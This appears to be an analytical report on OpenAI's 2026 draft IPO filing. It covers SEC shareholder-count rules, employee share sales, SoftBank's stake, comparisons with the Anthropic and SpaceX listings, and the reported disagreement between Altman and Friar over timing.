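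The risk of a shortage is a more plausible cause. In November 2025 the bank HSBC estimated that OpenAI would need another $207 billion even if its revenue passed $200 billion by 2030, Fortune reported. The March round covered less than 60% of that. OpenAI's managers also knew in June that 90% of the March money came from three companies, one of which was borrowing to pay. They could see that they might not raise $110 billion from three backers again, even without predicting a fall in AI shares.

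OpenAI's later behaviour suggests that it wasn't very worried about private money running short. A company with that worry would have had good reason to list while share prices were high, but Altman ruled out an immediate IPO in September, only weeks before the Nasdaq reached its record. Either OpenAI did not foresee the shortage or it thought it had enough cash to get through it.

The draft S-1 kept open the option of raising money from public investors, who had more of it. In November, while OpenAI was struggling to fill a $20 billion round, Anthropic raised more than $100 billion from its IPO. OpenAI could not count on the same demand, because Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss was only $567 million, about 4% of OpenAI's.

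## Shareholder limits, employee shares and early investors

OpenAI's shareholders could give it reasons to go public even while it had plenty of cash. It could eventually have more shareholders than the limits Altman mentioned on the podcast, and US law would then make it publish its accounts even if it stayed private. Its staff and early investors also want to be able to sell their shares. But OpenAI seems to have been under the limits when it filed, and its staff had been selling shares for years without a listing.

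### When a private company has to report

Under Section 12(g) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, a company with more than $10 million in assets must register with the SEC once a class of its shares has 2,000 holders, or 500 who are not accredited investors (SEC, *Exchange Act Reporting and Registration*, 2024). Accredited investors are institutions and people the SEC considers wealthy or expert enough to do without some of the usual protections. OpenAI passed the asset threshold long ago, so only the number of shareholders matters.

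A company counts its holders on the last day of its fiscal year and, if it is over a limit, has 120 days to register, according to the SEC's *Changes to Exchange Act Registration Requirements*. If OpenAI were over a limit on 31 December 2026, it would have to register by 30 April 2027. It was still not reporting publicly in June 2026, so it was presumably under both limits at the end of 2025.

The registration document contains much the same information as an S-1, and the company must then publish annual and quarterly reports. It does not have to sell shares or list on a stock exchange. Cooley GO, a law firm's website for start-ups, treats this as an exception, because companies generally start reporting only after deciding that the benefits of going public outweigh the drawbacks.

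Crossing a limit is hard to undo. A company of OpenAI's size generally has to keep reporting until it has fewer than 300 holders, according to the SEC's *Suspending Reporting Obligations* (2024). That count must include the many employees the company could leave out when it first counted its holders.

### Who counts as a shareholder

The law counts holders of record, the names in a company's share register. Under the federal rule *§ 240.12g5-1 Definition of securities “held of record”* (eCFR), an organisation counts as one holder however many people own it. If 400 clients of a bank each put $1 million into a fund that buys $400 million of a company's shares, the company adds one holder. SEC staff guidance reproduced by the accounting firm PwC confirms that the company doesn't have to count the fund's investors individually.

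Big custodians, which hold shares on behalf of other people's accounts, don't get this treatment. Each account counts separately, according to PwC's *How is the number of record holders determined under Rule 12g5-1?*

When counting its shareholders, a company can also leave out people who received their shares as pay, including former employees, and relatives who got such shares from them as a gift or in a divorce. It must count an outsider who buys shares from an employee.

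The table shows how 5,000 owners of an invented company can shrink to about 200.

| Owners | People | Holders of record that count |
|---|---|---|
| Current employees, paid in shares | 2,600 | 0 |
| Former employees who kept their shares | 900 | 0 |
| Bank clients who invested through three funds | 1,200 | 3 |
| Married couples who own shares jointly | 200 | 100 |
| Individuals who invested directly | 100 | 100 |
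| Total | 5,000 | 203 |

With 203 holders, the company is under both limits, even if none of them is accredited. It would reach 2,000 if 1,797 employees each sold a few shares to a different outsider. If they all sold to one of the three funds, or back to the company, the total would stay at 203. That is one reason private companies try to control who buys their employees' shares.

If a company knows, or has reason to know, that people hold its shares through a fund mainly to get around the rule, it must count those people individually. In the example, that would raise the total to 1,400. That is still under 2,000, but the company would reach the other limit if 500 of those people were not accredited.

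OpenAI's March sale to wealthy individuals through banks may therefore have added very few holders, if the banks pooled their clients' money. OpenAI has not published how many holders it has.

The counting rule was last amended in January 2021 and was still in force in August 2026. Allison Herren Lee, then an SEC commissioner, argued in 2021 that the SEC should consider a stricter count, because the names in a register are usually a poor guide to how many people have invested. Some members of Congress want a looser count. The U.S. Congress' *Small Business Relief Act* (2026) would exclude large institutional investors. A House committee approved the bill by 28 votes to 24 in December 2025, according to wtfvote.us' *Small Business Relief Act*, and it was waiting for a vote of the full House in May 2026. The bill would probably make little difference to OpenAI, which can have hundreds of institutional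 investors and still be far below the 2,000 limit.

### Google and Facebook

Before 2012 the limit was 500 holders, accredited or not, and it helped to push two large technology companies onto the stock market.

Google was over the shareholder limit at the end of 2003, so it had to start reporting by 29 April 2004. It filed its S-1 that day and began trading in August. Google was profitable and did not need the money, and its founders told investors that the legal deadline had sped up their decision.

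Facebook delayed reaching the limit for longer. It paid employees in a form of share award that SEC staff agreed in 2008 not to count toward the limit. In January 2011 it raised money through Goldman Sachs, which had planned to pool its clients' investments in a single vehicle. Facebook said at the time that it expected to pass 500 shareholders that year anyway and to start publishing accounts by 30 April 2012. It filed its S-1 in February 2012 and listed in May.

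Both companies could have published their accounts without listing on a stock exchange. But a company that has to show its finances to competitors already has one of the main drawbacks of being public. If it also lists, it can at least raise money and give its employees a market for their shares.

These precedents are less relevant to OpenAI than they seem. Six weeks before Facebook listed, Congress passed the JOBS Act, which raised the main limit to 2,000 shareholders and excluded most employee shares from the count. Under the new rules, Google and Facebook could probably have stayed private for longer.

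### Why staff want to sell

An employee whose wealth is mostly in OpenAI shares can be rich and still short of cash. With some share awards, tax is due when the employee receives the shares, whether or not anyone will buy them. At a tax rate of 40%, someone who receives $1 million of shares owes $400,000, which may be more than their salary. Employees may also want cash to buy a house, or want to keep some of their savings outside the company that pays them.

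These problems grow the longer a company stays private. 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026) quotes Javier Avalos, chief executive of Caplight, which tracks private share sales. He said that OpenAI's employees had fully owned their shares for some time and that companies at this stage feel pressure to help staff sell them.

OpenAI does this mainly through tender offers, in which it organises a sale at a set price and employees choose whether to sell. These are its main sales since the start of 2024.

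| Sale | Amount sold | Valuation of OpenAI | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Not announced | $86 billion | Investors led by Thrive Capital |
| Late 2024 | $1.5 billion | $157 billion | SoftBank |
| October 2025 | $6.6 billion | $500 billion | Investors including SoftBank and Thrive Capital |
| August 2026 | About $7 billion | $852 billion | OpenAI |

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024) reported that the February 2024 sale was originally due in 2023. Earlier offers had made it harder for former employees to take part and penalised those who had joined competitors. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI loosened these rules for the sale to SoftBank. Mascarenhas, in *OpenAI Employees Have Cashed Out $3 Billion in Shares*, put total staff sales since 2021 at nearly $3 billion. A much larger sale followed in October 2025.

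Staff sold less than they could have in that sale. The original plan was for them to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank and other investors (Clark, *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors*, 2025). OpenAI then raised the maximum to $10.3 billion and opened the sale to current and former employees who had held their shares for more than two years (Particle.news, *OpenAI Upsizes Employee Share Sale to $10.3 Billion at $500 Billion Valuation*). They sold $6.6 billion, about two-thirds of the maximum (Yeni Şafak, *OpenAI completes $6.6B share sale at $500B valuation*, 2025).

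The low take-up suggests that many employees did not urgently need cash, or that they expected a better price later. Those who waited did well, because the pre-money valuation in the next funding round was 46% higher. 金融界 reports something similar at Anthropic, where staff sold less in early 2026 than investors had reportedly been willing to buy, possibly because some preferred to wait for the IPO.

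### The offer at $687.69 a share

In the week that OpenAI announced its draft S-1, Altman told staff that the company would launch another tender offer "very soon" at $687.69 a share. This was apparently the sale OpenAI completed in August, since both used the price from the March funding round. At that price, $7 billion buys about 10 million shares, or 0.8% of the company. Current and former employees took part, but OpenAI did not publish detailed eligibility rules.

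OpenAI bought the shares itself this time, CTech reported. OpenAI spends no cash when SoftBank or Thrive Capital buys shares from employees, but a buyback uses money it could otherwise spend on computing. $7 billion would cover about two months of its forecast cash burn for 2027. A buyback also adds no new shareholders of record.

Reporters disagreed about what the sale implied for an IPO. 金融界 presented it as preparation for one. A TechCrunch article, republished by MENA Startup Digest as *OpenAI reportedly completes $7B employee share buyback at $852B valuation*, suggested that a listing might not be imminent because staff could now cash out without one. The sale is poor evidence for either view. OpenAI had been planning it since the March funding round, according to a CNBC report cited in 李's *IPO前再套现*, and staff would have benefited whether the IPO came in six months or three years.

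However, tender offers on this scale may not keep up with OpenAI's share-based pay, which was running at about $10 billion a year in 2026. If staff sell $7 billion a year, the value of their unsold shares will keep growing even if the share price stays the same. After an IPO, staff could sell on any trading day once the initial restrictions ended, and OpenAI would not have to find buyers or cash.

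### What SoftBank would gain from a listing

Large backers, like employees, want shares they can sell easily. Venture capital funds typically last about ten years and then have to return money to their own investors, which is much easier with shares that trade on an exchange. SoftBank has no such deadline, but it borrowed much of the money it put into OpenAI.

SoftBank's shares fell 13% after the June report of a delay, their steepest fall since August 2024, according to The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion*. The 13% may have been the day's low point, since Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, wrote that the shares fell "as much as" 13%. SoftBank's investors had been betting on an early listing, and those hopes had recently helped lift its market value above Toyota's.

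Hiroki Takei, a strategist at the Japanese bank Resona Holdings, gave Bloomberg one reason for the fall. He expected an OpenAI IPO to narrow the gap between SoftBank's market value and the value of its assets. Companies that mainly own stakes in other companies often trade for less than those stakes are worth, partly because outsiders can't check the value of the private ones. If such a company owns $100 billion of assets and its shares are worth $60 billion, the gap is 40%. If a listing makes investors more confident in the assets and the gap narrows to 30%, shareholders gain $10 billion, although the assets are worth no more than before.

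A listing would also help SoftBank, which has to refinance tens of billions of dollars of debt, if it used its OpenAI shares as security for loans. Lenders are usually more willing to accept listed shares because they can see the price every day and sell quickly if the borrower defaults. As a hypothetical example, if they would lend 20% of the value of private shares but 40% of the value of listed ones, a $65 billion stake could support $26 billion of loans instead of $13 billion.

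The delay was also awkward because SoftBank has a $40 billion bridge loan due in March 2027. Early investors usually promise not to sell for about six months after an IPO. If OpenAI had listed in September 2026, SoftBank could probably have started selling shares in the month the loan is due. If OpenAI lists in the first half of 2027, SoftBank would have to wait until at least the middle of that year. It could still repay the loan by borrowing elsewhere or selling other assets.

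SoftBank can't force OpenAI to go public, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints the board. But as of 8 June, OpenAI was still waiting for $20 billion from SoftBank, which gave it a reason to take SoftBank's wishes seriously.

### Why these pressures could wait

The shareholder limits could explain the June filing if OpenAI expected to pass one of them at the end of 2026. It would then have needed a registration document by April 2027, and a draft S-1 that SEC staff had already reviewed would have saved a lot of work. OpenAI's later plan to list in the first half of 2027 fits this explanation. But the dates are the only evidence for it, and OpenAI had ways to keep its number of shareholders down.

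Altman's June message to staff doesn't support this idea. In the passages that PYMNTS relays, he mentioned neither the shareholder limits nor employees' wish to sell their shares, though his readers would have been the people most pleased to hear about selling.

The filing alone also didn't help anyone who wanted to sell shares. The tender offer gave staff cash within about two months, and SoftBank needed an actual listing. Both had reasons to want OpenAI to go public eventually, and those reasons will get stronger as staff receive more shares and SoftBank's loans fall due. But they are a much weaker explanation for why OpenAI submitted a draft in June 2026.

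OpenAI can keep postponing a listing on these grounds for as long as someone will buy its employees' shares. Finding outside buyers became harder in the autumn. Investors who were reluctant to put $20 billion into the company probably would not have wanted to spend billions more on employees' shares, so OpenAI might have to pay for the next tender offer itself as well.

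## How the SpaceX and Anthropic listings bore on the decision

OpenAI had been considering an IPO since at least the previous autumn, but Anthropic and SpaceX probably affected when it filed and why it told the public. OpenAI announced its draft S-1 a week after Anthropic, a rival, announced its own, and four days before SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, began trading. The timing made it look as though OpenAI was racing them to the stock market.

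### The order of events

SpaceX merged with Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, so it competes with OpenAI in AI as well as for investors' money. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put its value after the merger at $1.25 trillion. On 28 May, Anthropic announced a $65 billion private round at a post-money valuation of $965 billion, which also put it above OpenAI's $852 billion, at least on paper.

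| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 June | Anthropic announces its draft S-1 |
| 8 June | OpenAI announces its draft S-1 |
| 11 June | SpaceX raises $75 billion at $135 a share |
| 12 June | SpaceX begins trading |
| Late October | Anthropic publishes its S-1 |
| 18 November | Anthropic prices its shares at $83 |
| 19 November | Anthropic begins trading and closes at $97.17 |

SpaceX raised $75 billion by selling 555,555,555 shares, according to Space Daily's *SpaceX raises a record $75 billion in its Nasdaq debut* (2026). The oil company Saudi Aramco held the previous IPO record, according to The Business Times' *SpaceX IPO raises US$75 billion in biggest debut of all time* (2026). The amount SpaceX raised later reached $85.7 billion because its banks used their option to buy extra shares at the IPO price. The shares rose 19% on their first day, according to the forecasting site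 FutureSearch, and then swung sharply.

Anthropic raised even more. On 17 November, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) still described a sale of 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would have raised $58 billion to $64 billion. A day later, the company and some of its shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for $81.3 billion. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) reported that this price valued Anthropic at roughly $1.5 trillion.

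When the sale closed on 20 November, Anthropic (2026) announced that its banks had bought another 147 million shares, which raised the IPO total to $93.5 billion. Seven technology companies also bought $26 billion of shares privately at the IPO price. Anthropic received a total of about $117.6 billion before fees, almost as much as the $122 billion that investors had promised OpenAI in March.

Anthropic began trading less than six months after submitting its draft S-1. At that pace, OpenAI would have listed in the last week of November.

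### Competing for the same money

Many large funds limit how much they invest in an industry as well as in a single company. If a fund allows itself $2 billion of shares in AI labs and buys $1.5 billion of Anthropic, it has only $500 million left for OpenAI unless it sells some Anthropic shares or raises its limit. Analysts made this argument in June. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* reported that being first could be decisive because investors might not want to buy into two big AI IPOs at once.

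SpaceX and Anthropic sold about $179 billion of shares to the public in just over five months. That was more than all US IPOs raised in 2021, the previous record year, when the research firm Renaissance Capital counted about $142 billion.

Anthropic had plenty of buyers. An early investor told the BBC that investors had ordered ten times as many shares as were on offer, Inquisitr reported. That probably exaggerates demand, because investors ask for more than they want when they expect to receive only part of their order. A fund that wants $100 million of shares and expects to get a tenth of its order will ask for $1 billion. Even so, Anthropic raised both the price and the size of its sale at the last minute, which it could hardly have done if buyers had been scarce.

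Some of OpenAI's backers also bought shares in Anthropic. The private buyers were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Microsoft and Nvidia had invested in OpenAI in March, and Nvidia reportedly planned to put more than $10 billion into Anthropic. Microsoft and Nvidia could invest in OpenAI again, but they had less reason to depend on it.

Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which led Anthropic's IPO, were also advising OpenAI in June, according to *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list* (Dina, 2026). Banks generally avoid selling shares in two similar companies within the same few weeks, so whichever company was ready later would probably have had to wait.

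### A public price for an AI lab

Once Anthropic's shares were trading, investors could use the share price to judge what OpenAI was worth. A common method is to divide one company's value by its annual revenue, then multiply the other company's annual revenue by the result.

Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year when it filed its draft in June, so its $965 billion valuation was about 21 times its revenue. OpenAI's second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion comes to about $27 billion a year, so its $852 billion valuation was about 32 times its revenue. At Anthropic's multiple of revenue, OpenAI would have been worth about $550 billion.

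OpenAI had a reason to list before Anthropic, while investors had no similar company to compare it with. But it also had a reason to wait, because its figures might improve.

In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion annualized, so its $1.5 trillion IPO valuation was 22 times annual revenue. OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion, or $40 billion annualized. At the same multiple, OpenAI would be worth about $880 billion, slightly more than in March but far below the $1.25 trillion it was asking for in its autumn round.

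The valuation that a comparison with Anthropic implies for OpenAI depends on how investors count Anthropic's shares. Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation at its IPO was fully diluted, meaning it included shares that employees and others have a right to receive later. The market value of $1.42 trillion reported on 30 November, when the shares closed at $106.45, must leave many of those out. Anthropic's fully diluted value that day would have been about $1.9 trillion, or 28 times its revenue. OpenAI would be worth about $1.1 trillion at that multiple. OpenAI can therefore ask for a higher valuation when Anthropic's shares rise, but it has to explain why its own valuation should not fall when they drop.

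### How the two companies' finances compared

OpenAI had revenue of $13.1 billion in 2025, against Anthropic's $4.6 billion. Anthropic's operating loss that year was more than $8 billion, or over $1.70 for each dollar of revenue, while OpenAI lost about $1.60. A comparison of their 2025 accounts would have favoured OpenAI.

By the time Anthropic listed, it would not have. The table shows 2026 in billions of dollars, apart from the margins.

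| Measure | Anthropic, from its prospectus | OpenAI, from press reports |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, first quarter | about 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Revenue, second quarter | 11.6 | 6.7 |
| Revenue, third quarter | 17.0 | 10.0 |
| Operating loss, third quarter | 0.6 | 13.5 |
| Adjusted operating margin, second quarter | 19% | -150% |
| Adjusted operating margin, third quarter | 15% | -109% |

The adjusted margins leave out share-based pay. Anthropic's margin also leaves out charges for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity. On this measure, Anthropic made a profit of 15 cents on each dollar of revenue in the third quarter, and OpenAI lost $1.09.

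*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) attributes Anthropic's return to an operating loss mainly to computing rented at short notice, which cost much more than computing under its long contracts. Anthropic's growth also slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. OpenAI grew by almost 50% in the third quarter, so it was no longer falling behind in percentage terms, although Anthropic still added more revenue in dollars.

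Anthropic's net loss makes its business look much worse than it is. The company lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but $94 billion of that was an accounting charge, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Like OpenAI's charge in 2025, it arose because the company's value had risen. Anthropic's operating loss over the same period was $1.26 billion.

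The revenue figures are not fully comparable either. Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share in some of these channels, as 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) explains. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 for AI and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic's method gives $100 of revenue and $20 of costs, while OpenAI's gives $80 of revenue. The profit is the same under both methods, so the two companies' operating losses are easier to compare than their revenue.

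Investors could also trust Anthropic's numbers more, because they came from a published prospectus. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue figure came from one unnamed person, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), and its loss figures came from unpublished documents that newspapers had seen.

Anthropic's advantage over OpenAI had narrowed on infrastructure commitments. In April, PitchBook put Anthropic's commitments at about a twelfth of OpenAI's. By the end of September, Anthropic had committed to spend $895.4 billion, with $447.5 billion due by the end of 2030, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Investors who worried about OpenAI's contracts therefore had reason to worry about Anthropic's too.

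None of this prospectus data was available when OpenAI announced its draft filing in June, but investors already favoured Anthropic. On 2 June PitchBook (2026) scored the quality of Anthropic's business at 8.2 out of 10 and OpenAI's at 4.8, based on measures such as revenue quality and capital efficiency. PitchBook warned that three of the score's five parts relied on information Anthropic had not yet published.

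### Cash, shares and index funds

Anthropic can use the IPO money to buy computing, cut its prices or hire OpenAI's researchers. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit at the end of September. The IPO and the private sale brought this to about $264 billion, before subtracting fees and later spending. OpenAI had more than $100 billion at the end of September and was burning cash much faster than Anthropic. But Anthropic owes $69.8 billion for computing in the year to September 2027, so the money it raised in November would cover about 20 months of payments at that rate.

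A listed company can also buy start-ups with its own shares more easily than a private company can, because the start-up's owners can look up what the shares are worth and, once any restrictions end, sell them on the stock market.

This is a smaller disadvantage for OpenAI than for most private companies, because so many people want its shares. In 2025 it used shares to buy io, a hardware start-up co-founded by the former Apple designer Jony Ive, in a deal worth about $6.5 billion. Listed shares also have a drawback, because if their price swings as sharply as SpaceX's did, someone selling a company may want more of them to make up for the risk.

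Index funds are another source of money that only listed companies can use. They hold every company in an index, usually in proportion to its size, and when a new company joins, they buy its shares whatever the price. If funds with $500 billion track an index and a new company makes up 3% of it, they have to buy $15 billion of its shares.

In February 2026 the stock exchange operator Nasdaq proposed letting very large newcomers into its Nasdaq-100 index after 15 trading days, when new companies had previously waited months or longer. By June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) referred to new index-inclusion rules that investors would first see in action with SpaceX. Under a 15-day rule, Anthropic could enter the Nasdaq-100 around 10 December. The S&P 500, which far more money follows, has traditionally required a year of trading and positive earnings, so both Anthropic and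 OpenAI would find it harder to join.

Faster index entry makes listing more attractive, but it gives a company little advantage for listing first. OpenAI could enter an index just as quickly if it listed in 2027, and index funds would have to buy its shares however much Anthropic stock they already held. They would fund the purchase by selling a little of everything else in the index, including Anthropic. Listing second would only delay this demand for OpenAI's shares by a few months.

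### What a company learns by going second

The company that lists later can watch how investors treat the earlier one. In this case, OpenAI could learn quite a lot.

OpenAI could see what price investors would accept. Some investors had objected when Anthropic sought a valuation of $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion, FutureSearch reported, but the IPO at $1.5 trillion attracted more buyers than the company could satisfy. Analysts disagreed about whether the $1.5 trillion valuation was cheap. Morningstar's Malik Ahmed Khan estimated that the shares were worth $92, while Jay Peters of NewEdge Wealth thought $1.2 trillion to $1.4 trillion was a reasonable valuation.

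OpenAI could also use Anthropic's listing to judge whether to sell shares to ordinary people. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares in its IPO for them, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). ChatGPT is better known to the public than Anthropic's Claude, so OpenAI might want to offer them a larger portion.

Investors also showed that they would accept an unusual system of control. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect most of the company's board, and the seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. OpenAI's nonprofit Foundation has even more power over OpenAI's board. Anthropic's reception suggests that the Foundation's power alone would not deter many investors, though they might be less willing to accept such control at a company with larger losses.

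Anthropic's prospectus also gave OpenAI competitive information that Anthropic could not look up about OpenAI. It disclosed that price cuts and discounts had reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. OpenAI had been cutting its own prices aggressively, so it could start to estimate how much this was hurting Anthropic.

The SEC can publish its letters to Anthropic starting about 17 December, and OpenAI's lawyers will then be able to read the SEC's questions as well. If the staff asked Anthropic how it counts sales through cloud companies or describes its computing contracts, OpenAI can answer those questions in its own S-1 before the SEC asks.

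The main risk of waiting is that the first company does badly. People who thought OpenAI should hurry often mentioned the ride-hailing companies Lyft and Uber, which listed six weeks apart in 2019. RBC Wealth Management's *Anthropic files for IPO before OpenAI amid race to the public markets* says Lyft, which listed first, performed better afterwards, while Uber ended its first day below its IPO price.

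Lyft's and Uber's IPOs don't show that going first is better. Lyft's shares fell below their IPO price on their second day of trading and had lost more than a quarter of their value by the time Uber listed in May. Uber then priced its shares near the bottom of its range, and they still fell. This was probably because investors had already lost money on a similar company, not because Lyft had used up the money they had to invest. If so, the second company's result depends on how the first one does, and OpenAI stood to gain from Anthropic's success.

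Axios argued on 2 June that the order of the listings would matter little. Wall Street knew both OpenAI and Anthropic well, and OpenAI's S-1 would probably be public by the time Anthropic set its price, so investors could compare the two directly. But the S-1 was not public by then. Investors had to value Anthropic without OpenAI's accounts, so OpenAI learned more from Anthropic's listing than the other way round.

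### What research finds about rivals' IPOs

In *IPO Waves, Product Market Competition, and the Going Public Decision*, Chemmanur and He (2011) concluded that a company may go public because its competitor might, even if it already has enough money for its plans. In their model of two companies in the same industry, going public is costly, but it gives a company cheaper capital and lets it take customers from a competitor that stays private.

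A simplified example shows why. Two companies are each worth $100 billion if both stay private. Listing costs a company $10 billion, and a company that lists alone takes $15 billion of business from the other. The table shows what one company is worth in each case.

| Its decision | If the rival stays private | If the rival lists |
|---|---|---|
| Stay private | $100 billion | $85 billion |
| List | $105 billion | $90 billion |

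The company is $5 billion better off if it lists, whatever the rival does. The same is true for the rival, so both list and end up with $90 billion each, instead of the $100 billion each would have had if both had stayed private. If listing cost more than the $15 billion of business at stake, say $20 billion, each company would be better off staying private whatever the other did.

Listing could force OpenAI to give up parts of the plans it thought were easier to carry out as a private company. If those plans were worth a lot, Anthropic's listing would not have been enough to make OpenAI list too.

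Chemmanur and He also tested their model on US companies. Those that went public during a wave of IPOs were less productive and later less profitable than those that listed at quieter times, but they held more cash. One would expect this if some of them had listed to keep up with competitors rather than because they needed money.

*The New Game in Town* (Hsu, Reed and Rocholl, 2010) measured the harm to competitors by tracking the share prices of listed companies when another company in their industry attempted an IPO. Their prices fell after completed IPOs and rose after withdrawn ones. A withdrawn IPO would normally look like bad news for the whole industry, so the rise suggests that investors thought the listed companies were better off without a newly funded competitor. The listed companies' operating performance also got worse after completed IPOs.

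*IPO Peer Effects* (Aghamolla and Thakor, 2022) found that drug developers were more likely to go public after a direct competitor did, beyond what a good market would explain. Companies in the same industry often list together simply because share prices are high, so the study compared companies whose direct competitors had just listed with others in the same industry at the same time. It used drug development because records show which private companies are working on treatments for the same disease.

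These studies make it plausible that Anthropic's plans influenced OpenAI, but they are little help in judging how much, because most of the companies in them were far smaller than OpenAI. A biotechnology company with one drug and 18 months of cash may be unable to match a competitor that has just raised $100 million without going public itself. OpenAI had already completed its March funding round, so cheaper public capital was worth less to it. It also did not need an IPO to prove to customers that it was a serious company.

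Competition for investors' money, however, is probably much stronger among very large listings. A drug company raising $100 million hardly affects how much is left for the next one, but Anthropic's sale was nearly a thousand times larger.

The research also mostly concerns completed IPOs, and OpenAI has only submitted a draft filing. In the model, a company that fears its competitor's listing goes public itself, but OpenAI was still private in December, after two competitors had gone public.

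### Whether OpenAI filed because of its rivals

The clearest report of a race to list came out more than four months before OpenAI filed. On 30 January 2026, *A reported OpenAI IPO later this year may test investor tolerance* (Nolan, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was preparing to list in the fourth quarter, partly to get ahead of Anthropic, and had started informal talks with banks and hired new finance executives. Nolan suggested that OpenAI might want to be first because Anthropic had told investors it might break even in 2028, two years before OpenAI, and because there was pent-up demand, especially among ordinary investors, for shares in a company that worked only on AI.

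OpenAI seems to have brought its plans forward that winter. On 29 October 2025 Reuters had reported that it was considering filing in the second half of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Mulling $1 Trillion IPO as AI Costs Compound*. Friar, the chief financial officer, had told some associates that the company aimed to list in 2027, though some advisers expected a listing in late 2026. By January the reported target was the fourth quarter of 2026, and OpenAI submitted its draft in June or earlier. Competition with Anthropic could explain some of this change, but so could OpenAI's rising need for money. The reports relied on unnamed people, and an OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that an IPO was "not our focus".

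The October report said OpenAI was already discussing raising at least $60 billion at a valuation of up to $1 trillion. The Financial Times did not report until December that Anthropic had hired lawyers to prepare for its own IPO. This timing suggests that Anthropic did not cause the filing. OpenAI may have known about Anthropic's plans earlier, but its capital needs and new corporate structure are enough to explain the October discussions.

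OpenAI could not have written its draft S-1 in the week after Anthropic's announcement, because writing one takes months. It may even have submitted the draft before 1 June, since it said only that it had done so "recently".

Reports that OpenAI was about to file appeared at least ten days before Anthropic announced anything. In the week that SpaceX published its S-1, the investment site Augment wrote that OpenAI was preparing a confidential filing "imminently". Augment's page has no date, but The Philadelphia Inquirer wrote on 29 May that Musk could start pitching SpaceX to investors the following week. The SEC requires a company to publish its S-1 at least 15 days before it starts pitching, so SpaceX must have published by about 21 May.

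OpenAI and Anthropic also had other reasons to file at almost the same time. Companies that want to include first-quarter accounts in a draft usually can't submit it before May. OpenAI may also have been waiting for the May verdict in Musk's lawsuit. SpaceX's IPO was about to test whether the market could absorb an enormous offering, so it made sense to be ready in case it could. SpaceX's success can't have persuaded OpenAI to file, because OpenAI announced its draft before SpaceX had sold a share.

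Anthropic's announcement better explains why OpenAI announced its draft filing than why it filed. OpenAI said it expected a leak, and journalists had more reason to look for one once Anthropic had filed. Staff, recruits and investors were also likely to ask whether OpenAI was falling behind. With a short notice, OpenAI could answer them without promising to list.

Anthropic's notice may also have influenced OpenAI's wording. Anthropic (2026) wrote on 1 June that its submission "gives us the option to go public after the SEC completes its review". A week later, OpenAI wrote that its own "gives us the option to go public sooner". Lawyers often use similar phrases, so the resemblance proves little, but OpenAI's staff had surely read Anthropic's notice.

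OpenAI did not act afterwards like a company determined to list first. It had reportedly not begun private meetings with investors by late June. It needed to publish its S-1 by about the end of October to have a chance of listing before Anthropic, but it still had not done so in early December.

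## The dispute over timing and the slip to 2027

Seventeen days after OpenAI announced its draft S-1, The New York Times reported that the company was leaning toward waiting until 2027 to list. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, had reportedly favoured 2027 since the previous October. Altman had reportedly wanted to go public in late 2026, although he was "0%" excited about running a public company. Price seems to have been the main reason for the delay in June, but it doesn't fully explain why OpenAI was still waiting in the autumn.

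### What Friar and Altman reportedly wanted

The Information reported on 5 April 2026 that Altman wanted an IPO as early as the fourth quarter, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Leaders At Odds Over IPO Plans*. Friar had suggested to colleagues that OpenAI might not be ready that year. According to the technology site Notebookcheck, she reportedly thought OpenAI still had organisational and procedural work to do before it could list, and she questioned whether it needed to spend so heavily on AI servers and whether its slowing revenue growth could support that spending.

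Altman dreaded running a public company, but he wanted the IPO sooner than Friar did, partly because they disagreed about spending. He planned to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030, and an IPO would help pay for it. Friar doubted the plan, so she had less reason to hurry, and a listing would have made OpenAI publish details of the contracts that worried her.

Friar also knew what a listing involves. Gizmodo's *‘Another Fundraise’* points out that she was chief executive of Nextdoor, a neighbourhood social network, when it went public. If OpenAI listed, she and Altman would both have to certify its accounts personally, but her department would have to produce them every quarter.

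Almost all of this comes from unnamed people, but the evidence for Friar's preference is fairly good. Reuters reported in October 2025 that she had told associates to expect a 2027 listing. Six months later, The Information reported her doubts about a 2026 listing, and one of its sources had spoken with her. In public, she said soon after the Reuters report that an IPO was "not on the cards right now", according to San Francisco Download (2026).

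Altman's wish for a 2026 listing also appears in more than one report, but he never confirmed it. In December 2025 he had said he didn't know whether OpenAI would go public the next year. The claim with the weakest support is that Friar's colleagues left her out of important discussions about infrastructure and capital. Outlook Business' *OpenAI IPO Tensions* (2026) relays it from The Information, whose report Reuters could not verify. Zitron, in *OpenAI CFO Doesn't Believe Company Ready For IPO*, adds that Friar had not reported to Altman since August 2025, which is unusual for a finance chief but doesn't show that they had fallen out.

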